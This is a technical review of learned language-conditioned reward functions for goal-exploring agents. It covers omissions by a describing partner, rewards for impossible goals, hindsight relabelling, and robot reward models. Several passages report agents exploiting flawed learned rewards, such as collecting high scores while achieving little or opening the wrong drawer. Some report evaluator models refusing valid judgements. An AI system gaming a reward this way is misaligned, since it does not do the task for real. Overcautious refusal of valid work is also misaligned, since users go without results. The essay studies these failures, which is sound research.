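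Several models scored close to zero on the new combination "was grasp", although they had learned "was" with other verbs. Karch and colleagues suggest that these models had tied "grasp" directly to the feature that marks an object as held, and ignored "was". A reward function with this fault would reward the agent while it holds the cat and stop once it lets go, when it should do the opposite. Compressing the sentence into a single vector before comparing it with the episode raised F1 by 0.45 to 0.71 but made results on "right of" worse, and no design was best for every kind of new combination.

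### Composition by rule

An agent can avoid such failures by learning only the meanings of the parts and combining them by fixed rules. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize basic facts, such as whether a robot has lifted the red box. A task is a small formal program that specifies which facts must become true and in what order. The agent computes its own reward by running the program on the classifier's outputs.

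In Li and colleagues' simulated robot world, no training episode involved more than one box, but the agent still learned to pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn. For comparison, they trained a network to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly, and even gave it advance information about which tasks would come up. In a simple grid world, this network predicted almost no reward for anything, probably because its training data contained so few successes. In the robot world, the policy trained on it collected high rewards from the network while achieving almost nothing.

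This is good evidence that built-in composition helps when data are scarce, but the method needs more than a partner's descriptions. Its training data are labeled with the basic facts that hold at every step, and its tasks are written in a formal language. Li and colleagues found that language models could translate written descriptions of rewards into that language, which would help with the tasks. Somebody would still have to choose and label the basic facts.

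### Reward models for robots

Robotic reward models are the current models most similar to IMAGINE's reward function. They work from camera images and ordinary English, and researchers train them on large collections of robot videos instead of one partner's descriptions. *ReWiND* (2025) learns a language-conditioned reward from about five demonstrations per task, then uses it to fine-tune a policy on new variations of the tasks without further demonstrations. As in the example of watering plants, the reward model scores the attempts and the policy improves through practice.

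Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found that such models can reward the wrong goal. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained its policy on scores from Robometer, a recent reward model. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the true outcome instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

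Robometer had earlier scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was one in which the robot had opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model could detect that a drawer had opened, but could barely distinguish the drawer named in the instruction from another one. An average F1 over many states could hide the same weakness in a reward function trained on descriptions if most of the negative examples are easy. Karch and colleagues checked for this in 2021 by testing their models on episodes that contained the right object or the right action but did not satisfy the sentence. F1 fell by less than 5%.

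The difference may lie partly in the negative examples. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey that also tests 27 such systems, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to judge success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover. To reject the wrong object, it needs examples of the wrong object or some other way to link the instruction to the scene. IMAGINE's inferred negatives provide such examples automatically, which is an advantage of a partner who describes everything. This advantage applies directly only to sentences the partner has used before.

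New wording can cause scoring errors even when the goal is familiar. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) paired 2,390 robot episodes with 21,673 paraphrased instructions and found that small changes in wording could change a model's score for the same episode. Models with stronger general abilities were also affected. IMAGINE's tests could not have revealed this problem, because Playground's grammar has one fixed wording for each goal.

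Robot policies have a similar weakness. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that policies given an unfamiliar instruction in a familiar scene tend to carry out the task they were trained on there. A reward model that detected when a policy had used the wrong object could correct this through practice, as IMAGINE's reward function corrected the agent when it gave food to plants. Robometer's scores for the two drawers were too similar to correct a policy this way.

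## When the partner leaves things out

IMAGINE's inferred negatives are correct only if the partner mentions everything the agent achieved. When the partner leaves something out, the agent stores a success as a failure because it treats unmentioned goals as not achieved, even though everything the partner said was true.

Until the partner first mentions a goal, leaving it out only delays the agent's discovery of it, because the agent infers negatives only for sentences it already knows. After that, each time the partner leaves out a goal that was achieved, the agent wrongly labels it as not achieved.

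### What the classifier learns from omissions

Suppose the partner mentions each achieved goal with the same probability q, whatever the state. If q is 0.3 and 100 episodes end with the hand holding something red, the labelling rule gives about 30 of those states the label 1 and 70 the label 0. Nothing in the states distinguishes the two groups, so the classifier minimises its training error by outputting the share of 1s, which is 0.3. The agent grants a reward only when the output is above 0.5. If the partner mentions fewer than half of the achievements, the agent would therefore never reward the goal, even with more data of the same kind.

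That is the result for raw data, but IMAGINE resamples its data so that 20% of the examples for each goal are positive. Let π be the share of episodes in which the agent achieves the goal. A share πq of all episodes gets the label 1, and a share π(1 − q) gets the label 0 although the agent succeeded. The share of false negatives among all the negatives is then

r = π(1 − q) / (1 − πq)

and after resampling, the classifier's output on a state that satisfies the goal is

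0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8r)

The table gives this output for several values. The agent withholds the reward wherever the number is below 0.5.

| Partner mentions (q) | Raw data | π = 5% | π = 20% | π = 40% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of achievements | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 60% of achievements | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 90% of achievements | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

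Resampling was meant to help with rare goals, and it also protects them from omissions. If the agent achieves a goal in fewer than a quarter of episodes, the output stays above 0.5 however rarely the partner mentions it, as long as there are enough positive examples to learn from. For common goals, resampling can hurt. With q at 60% and π at 50%, the raw data would give an output of 0.60 and a reward, while the resampled data give 0.47 and no reward.

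In Playground, broad goals come true most often. About 40% of the partner's sentences require the hand to be holding a living thing, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any cactus". An agent that had mastered all the partner's sentences and chose evenly among them would make "grasp any living thing" true in at least two episodes out of five. If the partner mentioned it 30% of the time, the classifier would output about 0.44 and the agent would get no reward for it. "Grasp red cat" is true in roughly one episode in a hundred, so the same partner's omissions would barely affect its reward.

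A specific goal might also recover by itself. If the classifier stops rewarding it, the agent gets worse at it, so fewer successes end up among the negatives and the classifier's output rises again. This doesn't happen with a broad goal, because the agent keeps achieving it while pursuing narrower ones.

One simple remedy is to make half of the examples positive instead of a fifth. The output on achieved states becomes 1/(1 + r), which is always above 0.5 because r is below 1. However, the classifier then overestimates every chance of success even more than before. For a goal that is true in 5% of states, it would grant the reward wherever the true chance exceeded 5%, compared with about 17% under IMAGINE's setting. The change is worthwhile if missed rewards harm the agent more than false ones do.

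Omissions also distort the F1 score that the agent uses to monitor its classifier, because IMAGINE computes it on held-out episodes that the partner also labels. With q at 0.3, a perfect classifier would reward every achievement, but the partner's labels would confirm only 30% of those rewards. The classifier's measured precision would be 0.3 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of only 0.46.

### Partners who skip what bores them

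I doubt that anyone omits things at random. A person watching the agent would probably comment the first few times it grew a lion and then stop bothering. The partner would then go quiet just as the agent became good at the task, so q would fall while π rose. If q went from 90% to 30% while π went from 5% to 50%, the output would drop from 0.98 to 0.38. Older examples would reduce the drop for as long as the agent kept them.

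People also leave out the obvious, such as that a red cat is a living thing. They are therefore often least likely to say the sentences that are true most often, which are the ones that omissions damage most.

Resampling can't correct for some patterns of omission. Suppose the partner mentions where the hand is only if nothing more interesting has happened. When the hand is in the top left, "Go top left" then gets the label 1 if the hand is empty and 0 if it is carrying something. The classifier can fit these labels perfectly by learning that the goal means "be at the top left with an empty hand", and its output for a hand carrying a cat will be close to 0 whatever the mix of examples. An agent trained on this reward would learn to drop the cat before going to the corner. A language model partner could cause the same problem if its omissions follow a pattern.

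### IMAGINE's tests with a less helpful partner

Colas and colleagues relaxed two of their assumptions about the partner, with five runs per condition. They varied presence (the share of episodes after which the partner speaks) and exhaustiveness (whether it mentions everything on its list that the agent achieved).

To test how often the partner needs to be present, they had it speak after only 10% of episodes, though it still described everything when it spoke. When these episodes were spread over the whole of training, agents that imagined goals did about as well on the held-out goals as non-imagining agents that had a partner after every episode. The loss from having 90% fewer descriptions therefore roughly cancelled the gain from imagining goals. When the partner was instead present for the same number of episodes at the start of training and then left, the imagining agents did significantly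 better than those non-imagining agents. In an earlier version of the paper, they also tested a partner who was present in 5% of episodes, and concluded that the agent copes with occasional presence.

Early descriptions are worth more because they give the agent a usable reward function sooner, and it can practise with that function for the rest of training. Playground also suits a partner who leaves early, since the agent comes across all the goals the partner can describe within its first few epochs of 600 episodes each. In an environment where the hard goals took much longer to reach, such a partner would never describe them.

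When the partner is absent for a whole episode, however, the agent can avoid false negatives. It can detect that nobody spoke and leave the episode out of the classifier's training data. This leaves fewer examples, but they are all correct.

The test of exhaustiveness seems closer to the problem of omission. After each episode, the partner gave one sentence that was true of the final state and one that was not. In the earlier version, it added more true sentences if the agent had achieved something new. With this partner, agents that imagined goals again performed as well as agents that had an exhaustive partner but did not imagine goals. This is impressive because an exhaustive partner supplies 192 labels per episode, one for each sentence on its list, while this partner supplied about two.

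But the explicit negative probably prevents the wrong labels that one would want to test. It would serve little purpose if the agent also stored every unmentioned goal as a failure, so presumably the agent stored only the sentences it was given. If so, all of its labels were correct, and the experiment shows that the reward function can learn from few labels, not that it can tolerate wrong ones. It would be a much harder test if the partner gave only one true sentence and the agent treated every other goal as a failure. When the agent held a red cat, the other "grasp" sentences alone would then produce four false negatives.

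Colas and colleagues did not test this condition directly, but the experiment would be simple to run in Playground. The partner would drop each true sentence with a fixed probability and offer no negatives, while the agent inferred negatives as usual. The calculation above predicts that rewards for broad goals would fail first.

### Successes stored as failures

Researchers who train reward functions from expert examples have studied a very similar fault more closely. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns rewards for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The expert's episodes are the positive examples and all of the agent's are negatives. This labelling is harmless while the agent always fails. Once the agent starts to succeed, its successes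 are labelled 0, like the achievements that a partner leaves out.

*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* dealt with this in 2018 with a system called AGILE. The agent moved coloured blocks around a five-by-five grid to follow one of 990 possible instructions, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model's positive examples were instructions paired with states that satisfied them. Its negative examples were states from the agent's own episodes, paired with the instruction the agent had been given. As the agent improved, more of these negative examples were actually successes, so the reward model became less accurate and the agent got worse again.

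To fix this, AGILE sorted the agent's states by the reward model's output and discarded the highest-ranked ones because they were probably successes. The best setting discarded the top 75% and used only the rest as negatives. With this setting, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5% and the agent's success rate reached 99.5%. When AGILE discarded fewer states, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

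A faulty classifier can choose its own training data because only its ranking of states has to be right. In the example with q at 0.3, the classifier outputs about 0.3 on raw data for states in which the agent has succeeded and about 0 for the rest. These outputs are too low to produce any rewards, but they still rank the successes highest.

Applying the method to a partner's descriptions would raise two difficulties. First, the right share of negatives to discard differs greatly between goals. With q at 0.3, fewer than 1% of the negatives for "grasp red cat" would be false, but about 32% of those for "grasp any living thing" would be. A single setting for all goals would either leave many false negatives in the second set or needlessly discard much of the first. Second, near misses also rank high. The AGILE researchers warn that discarding too much can remove the most informative negatives,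 which for a robot might be the episodes in which it opened the wrong drawer.

### Measuring the damage

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much of an agent's trouble comes from false negatives, which AGILE's results don't show. Working in BabyAI, a simulated world, they used the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and removed them from the discriminator's negatives. The agent itself never received the true reward. This method, which they call Oracle Filtering, is useful only for diagnosis because it requires the reward function one is trying to learn.

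They also proposed Fake Conditioning, a remedy that doesn't need the true reward. It still trains the discriminator on the agent's episodes as negative examples, but pairs each with a different, randomly chosen instruction. For example, an episode in which the agent went to the yellow key becomes a negative example for "go to the red ball". These negative labels are almost always correct, whether or not the agent succeeded at its own task. The best version added a second discriminator that learned to tell finished expert demonstrations from unfinished ones.

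The table shows success rates with one sixty-fourth as many expert demonstrations as plain imitation needed to solve each task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Standard GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Fake Conditioning, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | about 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | about 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | about 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

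In the first task, removing the false negatives accounts for almost the whole difference between an agent that fails half the time and one that hardly ever fails. The effect was smaller with the full set of demonstrations, where standard GAIL reached 98.7% on this task and Oracle Filtering 99.7%. This is probably because a discriminator can memorise the peculiarities of 2,000 demonstrations more easily than those of 125,000, and use them to separate the expert's successes from the agent's. Żołna and colleagues found the same fault in a task with only one instruction, where filtering raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set.

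The third task's results are harder to interpret. Fake Conditioning beat Oracle Filtering by more than 30 points, so it must have done more than remove false negatives. The second discriminator explains only part of the gap, because Fake Conditioning still reached 91.4% without it. Perhaps the swapped instructions force the discriminator to compare the episode with the sentence, whereas in standard GAIL it can often do well by recognising the expert's style.

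These figures suggest that omissions could seriously damage a reward learned from descriptions, but they don't apply directly. GAIL treats all of the agent's successes as failures, while a partner who omits things still labels some successes correctly. GAIL also takes its positives from the expert and its negatives from the agent, so the discriminator can nearly always separate them by some irrelevant feature. In IMAGINE, both come from the agent's own episodes. If the partner omits things at random, no such feature exists, and the classifier can fit the wrong labels only by memorising individual states.

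Fake Conditioning is also close to what LE2 and IMAGINE do, since both pair an episode with sentences that are supposed to be false of it. It works in BabyAI because an episode that satisfies one instruction rarely satisfies another. In Playground, a sentence chosen at random would also usually be false, but "grasp any living thing" would be true in at least two cases out of five. Even incomplete descriptions from the partner prevent some true sentences from being treated as false.

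### Treating silence as missing information

Another approach is to stop treating unmentioned goals as failures. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) treat only the expert's examples as known successes, and the agent's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. This is called positive-unlabelled learning. A classifier can be trained without labelled failures if the share of successes in the mixture is known, because the loss on the failures can then be calculated.

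Call this share η. Let R⁰ of a set of states be the average loss the classifier would incur if every state in the set were a failure. The loss on the mixture is the loss on its successes plus the loss on its failures, each weighted by its share, so

(1 − η) · R⁰(failures) = R⁰(mixture) − η · R⁰(known successes)

Both terms on the right can be computed without negative labels. Suppose η is 0.3 and the classifier outputs 0.9 for every success and 0.1 for every failure. With the usual logarithmic loss, treating a success as a failure gives a loss of 2.30, and treating a failure as a failure gives 0.105. The average over the mixture is 0.3 × 2.30 + 0.7 × 0.105, or about 0.76. Nearly all of this comes from successes that the classifier recognised correctly but that the ordinary rule would penalise. Subtracting 0.3 × 2.30 leaves about 0.07, which is the true failures' contribution to the average.

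If a large neural network memorises the known successes, the subtraction can push the estimated loss below zero, which is impossible for a real loss. Xu and Denil therefore used a version that stops the estimate from going much below zero.

The experiments used simulations of a two-legged walker and a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. The reward model worked from camera images. Every method did well on the walker. On the lifting task, with 50 demonstrations, the new method came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL, even though GAIL had been strengthened with altered copies of the images. On stacking, the new method beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance.

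The discriminators' outputs during the lifting task help explain the difference. GAIL's discriminator kept recognising the expert demonstrations it had trained on, but it recognised fewer and fewer of those it hadn't seen. It was memorising particular demonstrations, as one would expect if it had no other way to distinguish them from the agent's successes. The positive-unlabelled discriminator recognised both seen and unseen demonstrations throughout.

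Xu and Denil also used the method to decide when to trust a reward model trained on a limited set of scored states. They trained a second classifier with the scored states as positives and the agent's experience as unlabelled, and set the reward to zero in any state it classified as unreliable for the reward model. Without this check, the arm collected rewards after dropping the object, because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view. When they treated the agent's experience as negative instead, the rewards were too low.

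The weak point is that somebody has to supply η. In the lifting task, the discriminator rejected almost everything when η was too low and accepted almost everything when it was too high. Xu and Denil found by trial that 0.5 worked best and kept it fixed, although the share of successes it estimates rises as the agent learns. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct and suggest a running estimate.

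With a partner's descriptions, the unmentioned goals would be the unlabelled examples, and each goal would need its own η. This would be the share r from the earlier formula, which ranges from under 1% for "grasp red cat" to about a third for "grasp any living thing" and changes as the agent improves. The partner could help by occasionally going through its whole list, say after one episode in fifty. Comparing these complete descriptions with its ordinary ones would give an estimate of q, which could then be used to estimate r for each goal.

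However, no value of η would correct for omissions that follow a pattern, because the subtraction works only if the known successes resemble the hidden ones. If the partner never mentions the hand's position while the hand is carrying something, the known successes for "go top left" contain no such states and give the classifier no evidence that such states count as successes.

Occasional verdicts would help here too, if the agent chooses what to ask about. It could ask about a goal that the partner didn't mention but that its own classifier ranks highly. A "yes" would recover a success the partner skipped, and a "no" would supply a reliable near miss, which AGILE would have thrown away. Xu and Denil derive a loss that combines known successes, known failures and unlabelled examples, but leave testing it to future work.

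## Impossible goals and wrongly granted rewards

Omissions make the agent withhold rewards it has earned. The agent can also make the opposite error and reward itself for something that didn't happen. This error is hardest to control for goals that nobody has described, some of which, such as "grow red lamp", can't be achieved at all.

### What the classifier can know about growing lamps

The partner never uses "grow red lamp" or "grow red cactus", so neither sentence receives a label. For both, the reward function has to combine what it learned about "grow" from animals with what it learned about "lamp" or "cactus" from grasping.

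If the reward function has learned that "grow" requires an object of the named type to have become larger, it will correctly return 0 for "grow red lamp" in every state, even though it was never taught that lamps can't grow. This is plausible because the trained function gives high weight to changes in size.

A slightly looser rule would produce false positives. When the agent chooses "grow red lamp", the simulation puts a red lamp, a supply and one random object in the scene. If the random object is a red lion and the agent feeds it, something red has grown. From the partner's descriptions, the reward function has learned to tell a growing lion from a growing cat, but not to reject a growing lion when the sentence names a lamp. If what it learned about "lamp" from grasping carries over imperfectly to growing, it may reward the agent for feeding the lion, and the agent will learn to do that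 whenever its goal is to grow a lamp.

The function could also have learned to detect a hand that is next to the named object and holding something else, since this is often the case when an animal grows. It would then reward the agent for bringing water to the lamp.

### The inventory of imagined goals

The 136 sentences that IMAGINE can imagine, once it knows all the described goals, fall into four groups.

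| Kind of sentence | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable | grow red cactus | 56 |
| Growing furniture or supplies | grow red lamp | 56 |
| Going to a zone that the grammar doesn't contain | go left top | 12 |
| Ungrammatical | grasp red blue thing | 12 |

Colas and colleagues give the achievable share as 45%, but 56 out of 136 is 41%. The share depends partly on what counts as impossible. They list "go left top" as unachievable, though most people would take it to mean "go top left", which the agent can do. Counting the four sentences like this as achievable would raise the share to 44%.

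A false positive on an ungrammatical sentence probably does little harm. If the reward function treats "grasp red blue thing" as "grasp any blue thing", the agent has two names for one goal. Rewards for growing furniture are more worrying because the instruction to grow furniture has a clear meaning and the reward contradicts it.

Impossible goals take up training episodes even when the reward function always correctly returns 0 for them. The agent draws half of its goals from the imagined ones, so if it samples them evenly, about 29% of its episodes go to goals it can't reach.

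### Adding more nonsense

Colas and colleagues varied the share of imagined goals that were achievable. Agents that imagined only achievable goals did no better on the held-out goals than ordinary IMAGINE agents, so the 80 other sentences seem to do little harm.

They then added a random string of known words for each of those 80 sentences, which they say lowers the achievable share to about 26%. Imagining goals then no longer significantly improved generalization over not imagining any. The gain may have shrunk rather than disappeared, since a non-significant difference across ten runs doesn't rule out a real one.

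Less practice on achievable imagined goals may explain part of this, since adding nonsensical goals would reduce the share of episodes spent on them from about 21% to 13%. In the variant with only half of the usual imagined goals, that share stayed the same and the gain remained significant.

The kind of impossible goal could also matter. Most of the impossible sentences in the ordinary inventory are well formed, so a reward function that has learned what their parts mean can correctly return 0. It has no such basis for judging a random string of words, so its output could be almost anything. The experiment changed both the number and kind of impossible goals, so it can't show which change caused the harm.

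The agents with added nonsense still explored more than agents that imagined nothing, at least by the paper's measure. This measure counts how often certain interactions occur in the last 600 episodes, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. The increase was in interactions related to the held-out goals. For interactions that the partner describes, the count was lower than for agents without imagination. Colas and colleagues attribute this to time spent on meaningless goals.

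*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* counts how often agents carried water or food to furniture or to another supply. This achieves nothing in Playground, but the paper treats it as exploration because an observer would see a purpose in it, and compares it to a child feeding a doll. Agents did this more often when they imagined goals such as "grow any lamp", but not when they imagined only achievable goals. A higher exploration score on this measure therefore partly reflects more attempts at impossible goals.

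False rewards for delivering water would explain why the agents water lamps, but the behaviour doesn't require them. A policy that has learned to bring supplies to animals may do the same for a lamp, and when the reward is always 0, no other behaviour would earn more.

Colas and colleagues did not report the function's outputs on impossible goals, which are the only evidence that could settle this. Their F1 of 0.64 covers the achievable held-out goals, and F1 would be the wrong measure for impossible ones because there are no real achievements for the function to recognise. The false positive rate would be more useful, which for impossible goals is the share of states in which the function returns 1. Measuring it would take little work, since the environment and the agent's code are public. One could run a trained reward function on the 56 sentences about growing furniture and supplies, over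 a set of stored episodes, then count the 1s and check whether they occur mainly when something else in the scene has grown.

### Why relabelling collects the mistakes

Hindsight relabelling makes a low false positive rate much more serious because the agent searches for goals that the reward function accepts. In a hypothetical example, the agent tests a state against 40 candidate goals, of which the state satisfies 2%, or 0.8 on average. The reward function has a recall of 0.9, so it accepts 0.72 of these. Its false positive rate is 2%, so it also accepts 0.78 of the 39.2 goals that the state doesn't satisfy. About 52% of the goals it accepts are therefore false positives.

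Almost 98% of this function's outputs are correct, but relabelling selects the cases where it returned 1. IMAGINE also ensures that half of the steps in each batch used to train the policy carry a reward. If all of these rewarded steps came from relabelling, 26% of the batch would be false successes.

A reward function with a good F1 can still grant many rewards wrongly, because F1 depends on how common successes are in the test set. The function in the example has an F1 of 0.62 on the 40 candidates, but it would score 0.92 on a test set in which the goals are achieved in 30% of states. The published F1 on held-out goals was measured on a trained policy's episodes, where successes were presumably much more common than among randomly chosen candidates.

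Current models that judge robot success would do far worse in such a search. The best of the thirteen tested in *FailBench* (2026) had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If both were 0.77, it would accept about 15 false goals for every true one, and 94% of the relabelled successes would be false.

Impossible goals make the problem worse. IMAGINE draws its candidates from both described and imagined goals, so about 12 of the 40 would be impossible. At a false positive rate of 5%, these 12 alone would add about 0.6 false successes per step, almost as many as the 0.72 real ones in the example.

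The mistakes would also be unevenly spread across goals. For an achievable goal, the policy can still learn from the real successes mixed in with the false ones, but for "grow red lamp" every success is false. Much of the damage should be limited to that goal, since the policy receives the goal as an input. But the agent uses one network for all goals, so learning to feed a lion when the goal is to grow a lamp could also affect what it does when the goal is to grow a cactus.

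### Stricter rewards and several reward functions

Raising the threshold for granting a reward is a simple way to reduce false positives. IMAGINE's threshold of 0.5 is lenient because it oversamples positive examples. For a goal that is achieved in 5% of states, an output of about 0.83 corresponds to a true probability of one half. If a stricter threshold lowered the false positive rate in the example from 2% to 0.5%, and recall to 0.7, the share of false successes would fall from 52% to 26%.

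*VLAW* (2026) used this method with a vision-language model that judged videos of robots. The model classified too many failures as successes when asked for a yes or no. Counting an episode as a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced the false positives, though the check used just 40 hand-labelled episodes. A threshold can't help when the model is confidently wrong, which is quite possible for a sentence it has never trained on.

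Colas and colleagues proposed, but did not test, training several reward functions and comparing their outputs on the same episodes. They expected the outputs to agree for meaningful goals, which resemble known ones, and to differ more for meaningless goals, which the agent could then drop.

Agreement between separately trained reward functions would be a poor guide to whether a goal is possible. If the functions have all learned that growing means getting larger, they will agree on "grow red lamp" by always returning 0, and the agent will keep the goal. The agent can't drop every goal that has never earned a reward, because "grow red cactus" also earns none until the agent first waters a cactus. Filtering by agreement might also discard goals worth practising. F1 on the achievable held-out goals varied widely between runs, so separately trained functions probably disagree about many of those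 goals too.

Several functions may be more useful for deciding when to grant a reward. In the example, if three functions with independent errors had to agree on each reward, false positives would almost disappear, while recall would fall from 0.9 to 0.73. But functions with the same design, trained on the same descriptions, are likely to share some mistakes. If half of each function's false positives were common to all three, about 40% of the relabelled successes would still be false.

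### Giving up on goals that never improve

The agent could also avoid impossible goals by tracking its own progress. Colas and colleagues suggested this for imagined goals, and Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in *MAGELLAN*, using Little-Zoo, a text world based on Playground. They made 80% of the 25,000 training goals impossible because the named object was missing, couldn't grow (like a desk), or needed water that the scene didn't contain.

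Their agent, a small language model, predicted its chance of success at each goal and more often chose goals for which this prediction had recently changed. The prediction doesn't change for goals the agent always fails, so it chose such goals less and less. Within 500,000 episodes, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every category of achievable goal, while agents that chose goals at random or tracked progress on each goal separately did not. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into groups learned even faster, partly because all the impossible goals were in one group that it could easily ignore.

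Little-Zoo gave the agent accurate feedback on whether each attempt had succeeded. With a learned reward, the same method could backfire. If the reward function counted a growing lion as a growing lamp, the agent's apparent success at growing lamps would rise as it got better at feeding lions. Growing lamps would then seem worth practising, at least until the agent had mastered feeding lions.

### Telling the agent what did not happen

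Explicit negative descriptions could supply the missing labels. IMAGINE's partner gave such descriptions in one experiment, but it drew them from its usual list of sentences, which included none about a lamp growing. A person could say "the lamp didn't grow" after a failed attempt, and the reward function might generalize from a few such remarks to sofas and tables.

But the partner would have to say the same about a cactus that the agent had tried to feed. If the reward function receives only negative examples for growing cacti, it may learn that cacti never grow. Negative examples for new goals are therefore safe only if the partner also describes successes when they occur. The partner knows that lamps can't grow, but a training example that pairs one state with one sentence can't express this.

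Tests of robotic reward models provide some evidence about which negative examples are needed in training. In a further test of Robometer, Luo and colleagues took 3,584 recorded attempts to open a drawer and changed only the instruction. When it became "pick up the cup", the model's average probability of success fell below 0.02, whatever the robot had done. But when the instruction named the other drawer, the scores rose for attempts that had opened the original one, even though these attempts now counted as failures. Luo and colleagues conclude that Robometer would need training examples of the same action on a different object. Rewarding an agent for growing a lion when its goal is to grow a lamp would be the same kind of mistake.

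### Refusing to judge

IMAGINE's reward function can return only 0 or 1, so it can't indicate that a goal makes no sense in the current scene. Newer evaluators have a similar weakness. When Liang and colleagues tested 27 of them on robot videos, none signalled that the camera view lacked the evidence needed to judge the task.

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would decline to judge when the task didn't match the scene. The researchers showed 14 vision-language models, including GPT-5, a demonstration of a task and one image, and asked how far the task had progressed. In some cases they replaced the main object in the written instructions, or edited the image to recolour, replace or remove it. The correct answer in these cases was "N/A", but most models still gave a percentage.

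Zhang and colleagues also trained their own small model on examples that included such mismatches, and it recognised them consistently. Some models had the opposite problem and refused too often. InternVL3.5-38B, one of the larger models, was fairly good at spotting mismatches but also refused to judge 38% of the valid cases. Asking models to reason first helped most of them spot mismatches, but it made Qwen2.5-VL-72B refuse 29% of the valid cases with written demonstrations, up from none.

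A missing object is easier to detect than an impossible action. *D&A* (2026) prompts a vision-language model to report 0% progress throughout if all the required objects are absent. That rule wouldn't flag the impossible goal "grow red lamp", because the lamp is present.

A robot's policy is unlikely to prevent wrongly granted rewards by refusing to act on impossible goals. In *InstructMove* (2026), a policy told to pick up an object that wasn't in the scene reached for some other object in 99% of scenes and lifted one in 66%. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight policies on instructions with false premises, including physically impossible actions. Even when the policies failed, they often kept moving towards the original target, and telling them to check the premises first did not reliably help. A reward function for such a robot would have to judge many convincing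 attempts at impossible goals.

Screening goals before acting on them can also keep an agent from achieving feasible ones. *Cartender* (2026) trained a driving system to score how well an instruction fits the scene and to give poorly fitting instructions less influence. This reduced the share of infeasible instructions it carried out from 53% to 14%, but in a separate test it also reduced the share of feasible requests it fulfilled from 62% to 44%. Screening could hinder an autotelic agent more, because a goal it has never achieved, such as growing a cactus, may look infeasible until the agent first achieves it.

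## Theory and added-noise experiments on which error costs more

A designer can usually make a learned reward stricter, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Whether this helps depends on which error does more harm. To find out, several groups have added errors to a correct reward and measured how well an agent learns from it.

### Flipping rewards at a set rate

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) trained a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a chosen point. The true reward was 1 near the point and −1 everywhere else. Separate experiments added false positives, where each failure had a fixed chance of earning the reward for success, and false negatives, where each success had a fixed chance of earning the reward for failure. The agent used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm, with hindsight relabelling. It still learned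 the task at very high false negative rates, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose.

Their explanation is that a false positive draws the agent back to a state that doesn't achieve the goal. After a false negative, the agent can still earn rewards in other states that satisfy the goal, so the error only slows learning and perhaps makes the final policy slightly worse.

This explanation fits a classifier that makes the same mistake every time in the same state. It fits random flips less well, because they don't make any wrong state more attractive than another. A 20% false positive rate raises the average reward for failure from −1 to −0.6, and a 20% false negative rate lowers the average reward for success from 1 to 0.6. In both cases, the average reward for success is still 1.6 higher than for failure.

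The number of errors probably matters more. If 5 steps in 100 are successes, a 20% false positive rate adds 19 false rewards to the 5 real ones, while a 20% false negative rate removes one real reward. Equal error rates in the experiment therefore produce very unequal numbers of errors. An autotelic agent faces the same imbalance because most of its goals are unmet most of the time.

Lin and colleagues then built a reward with no false positives at all, which pays only when the camera image exactly matches an image of the goal. Two images almost never match exactly, so nearly all the rewards come from relabelling steps with the image they reached. With two additions, this did nearly as well as the true reward, including on a real arm. One addition ensured that about 45% of all the steps used in training earned a reward. The other discarded supposed failures when the agent's own value estimate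 suggested that it had reached the goal. Without this filter the agent didn't learn to push a rope into shape, and without either addition training on the real arm diverged. False negatives were therefore easier to tolerate than false positives, but far from harmless. (All of these experiments used only two random seeds.)

They also prove that an agent accepting only the exact goal needs at most *d* extra steps, where *d* is the longest trip between any two states that satisfy the goal. For a gripper that has to come within a few centimetres of a point, *d* is small. The harm can be much greater with language goals. If the reward function for "grasp any red thing" recognises only red cats, the agent will go past a red sofa to reach a red cat, and in a scene with no red cat it will never earn a reward.

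An agent could get something close to the exact-match reward by relabelling final states only with sentences its partner had just said. This would produce no false positives as long as the partner was truthful. However, the agent could not practise imagined goals this way, and IMAGINE uses its classifier instead.

### The pessimism argument

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, give a theoretical reason to fear false positives more. Their agents follow a fixed list of instructions towards a final goal that pays a reward of 1. A vision-language model pays extra rewards along the way when the agent seems to be following the current instruction. They treat these extra rewards as a heuristic, h(s), which estimates how much reward the agent can still collect from state s. The heuristic is pessimistic if, for every state,

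max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E h(s′) ] ≥ h(s)

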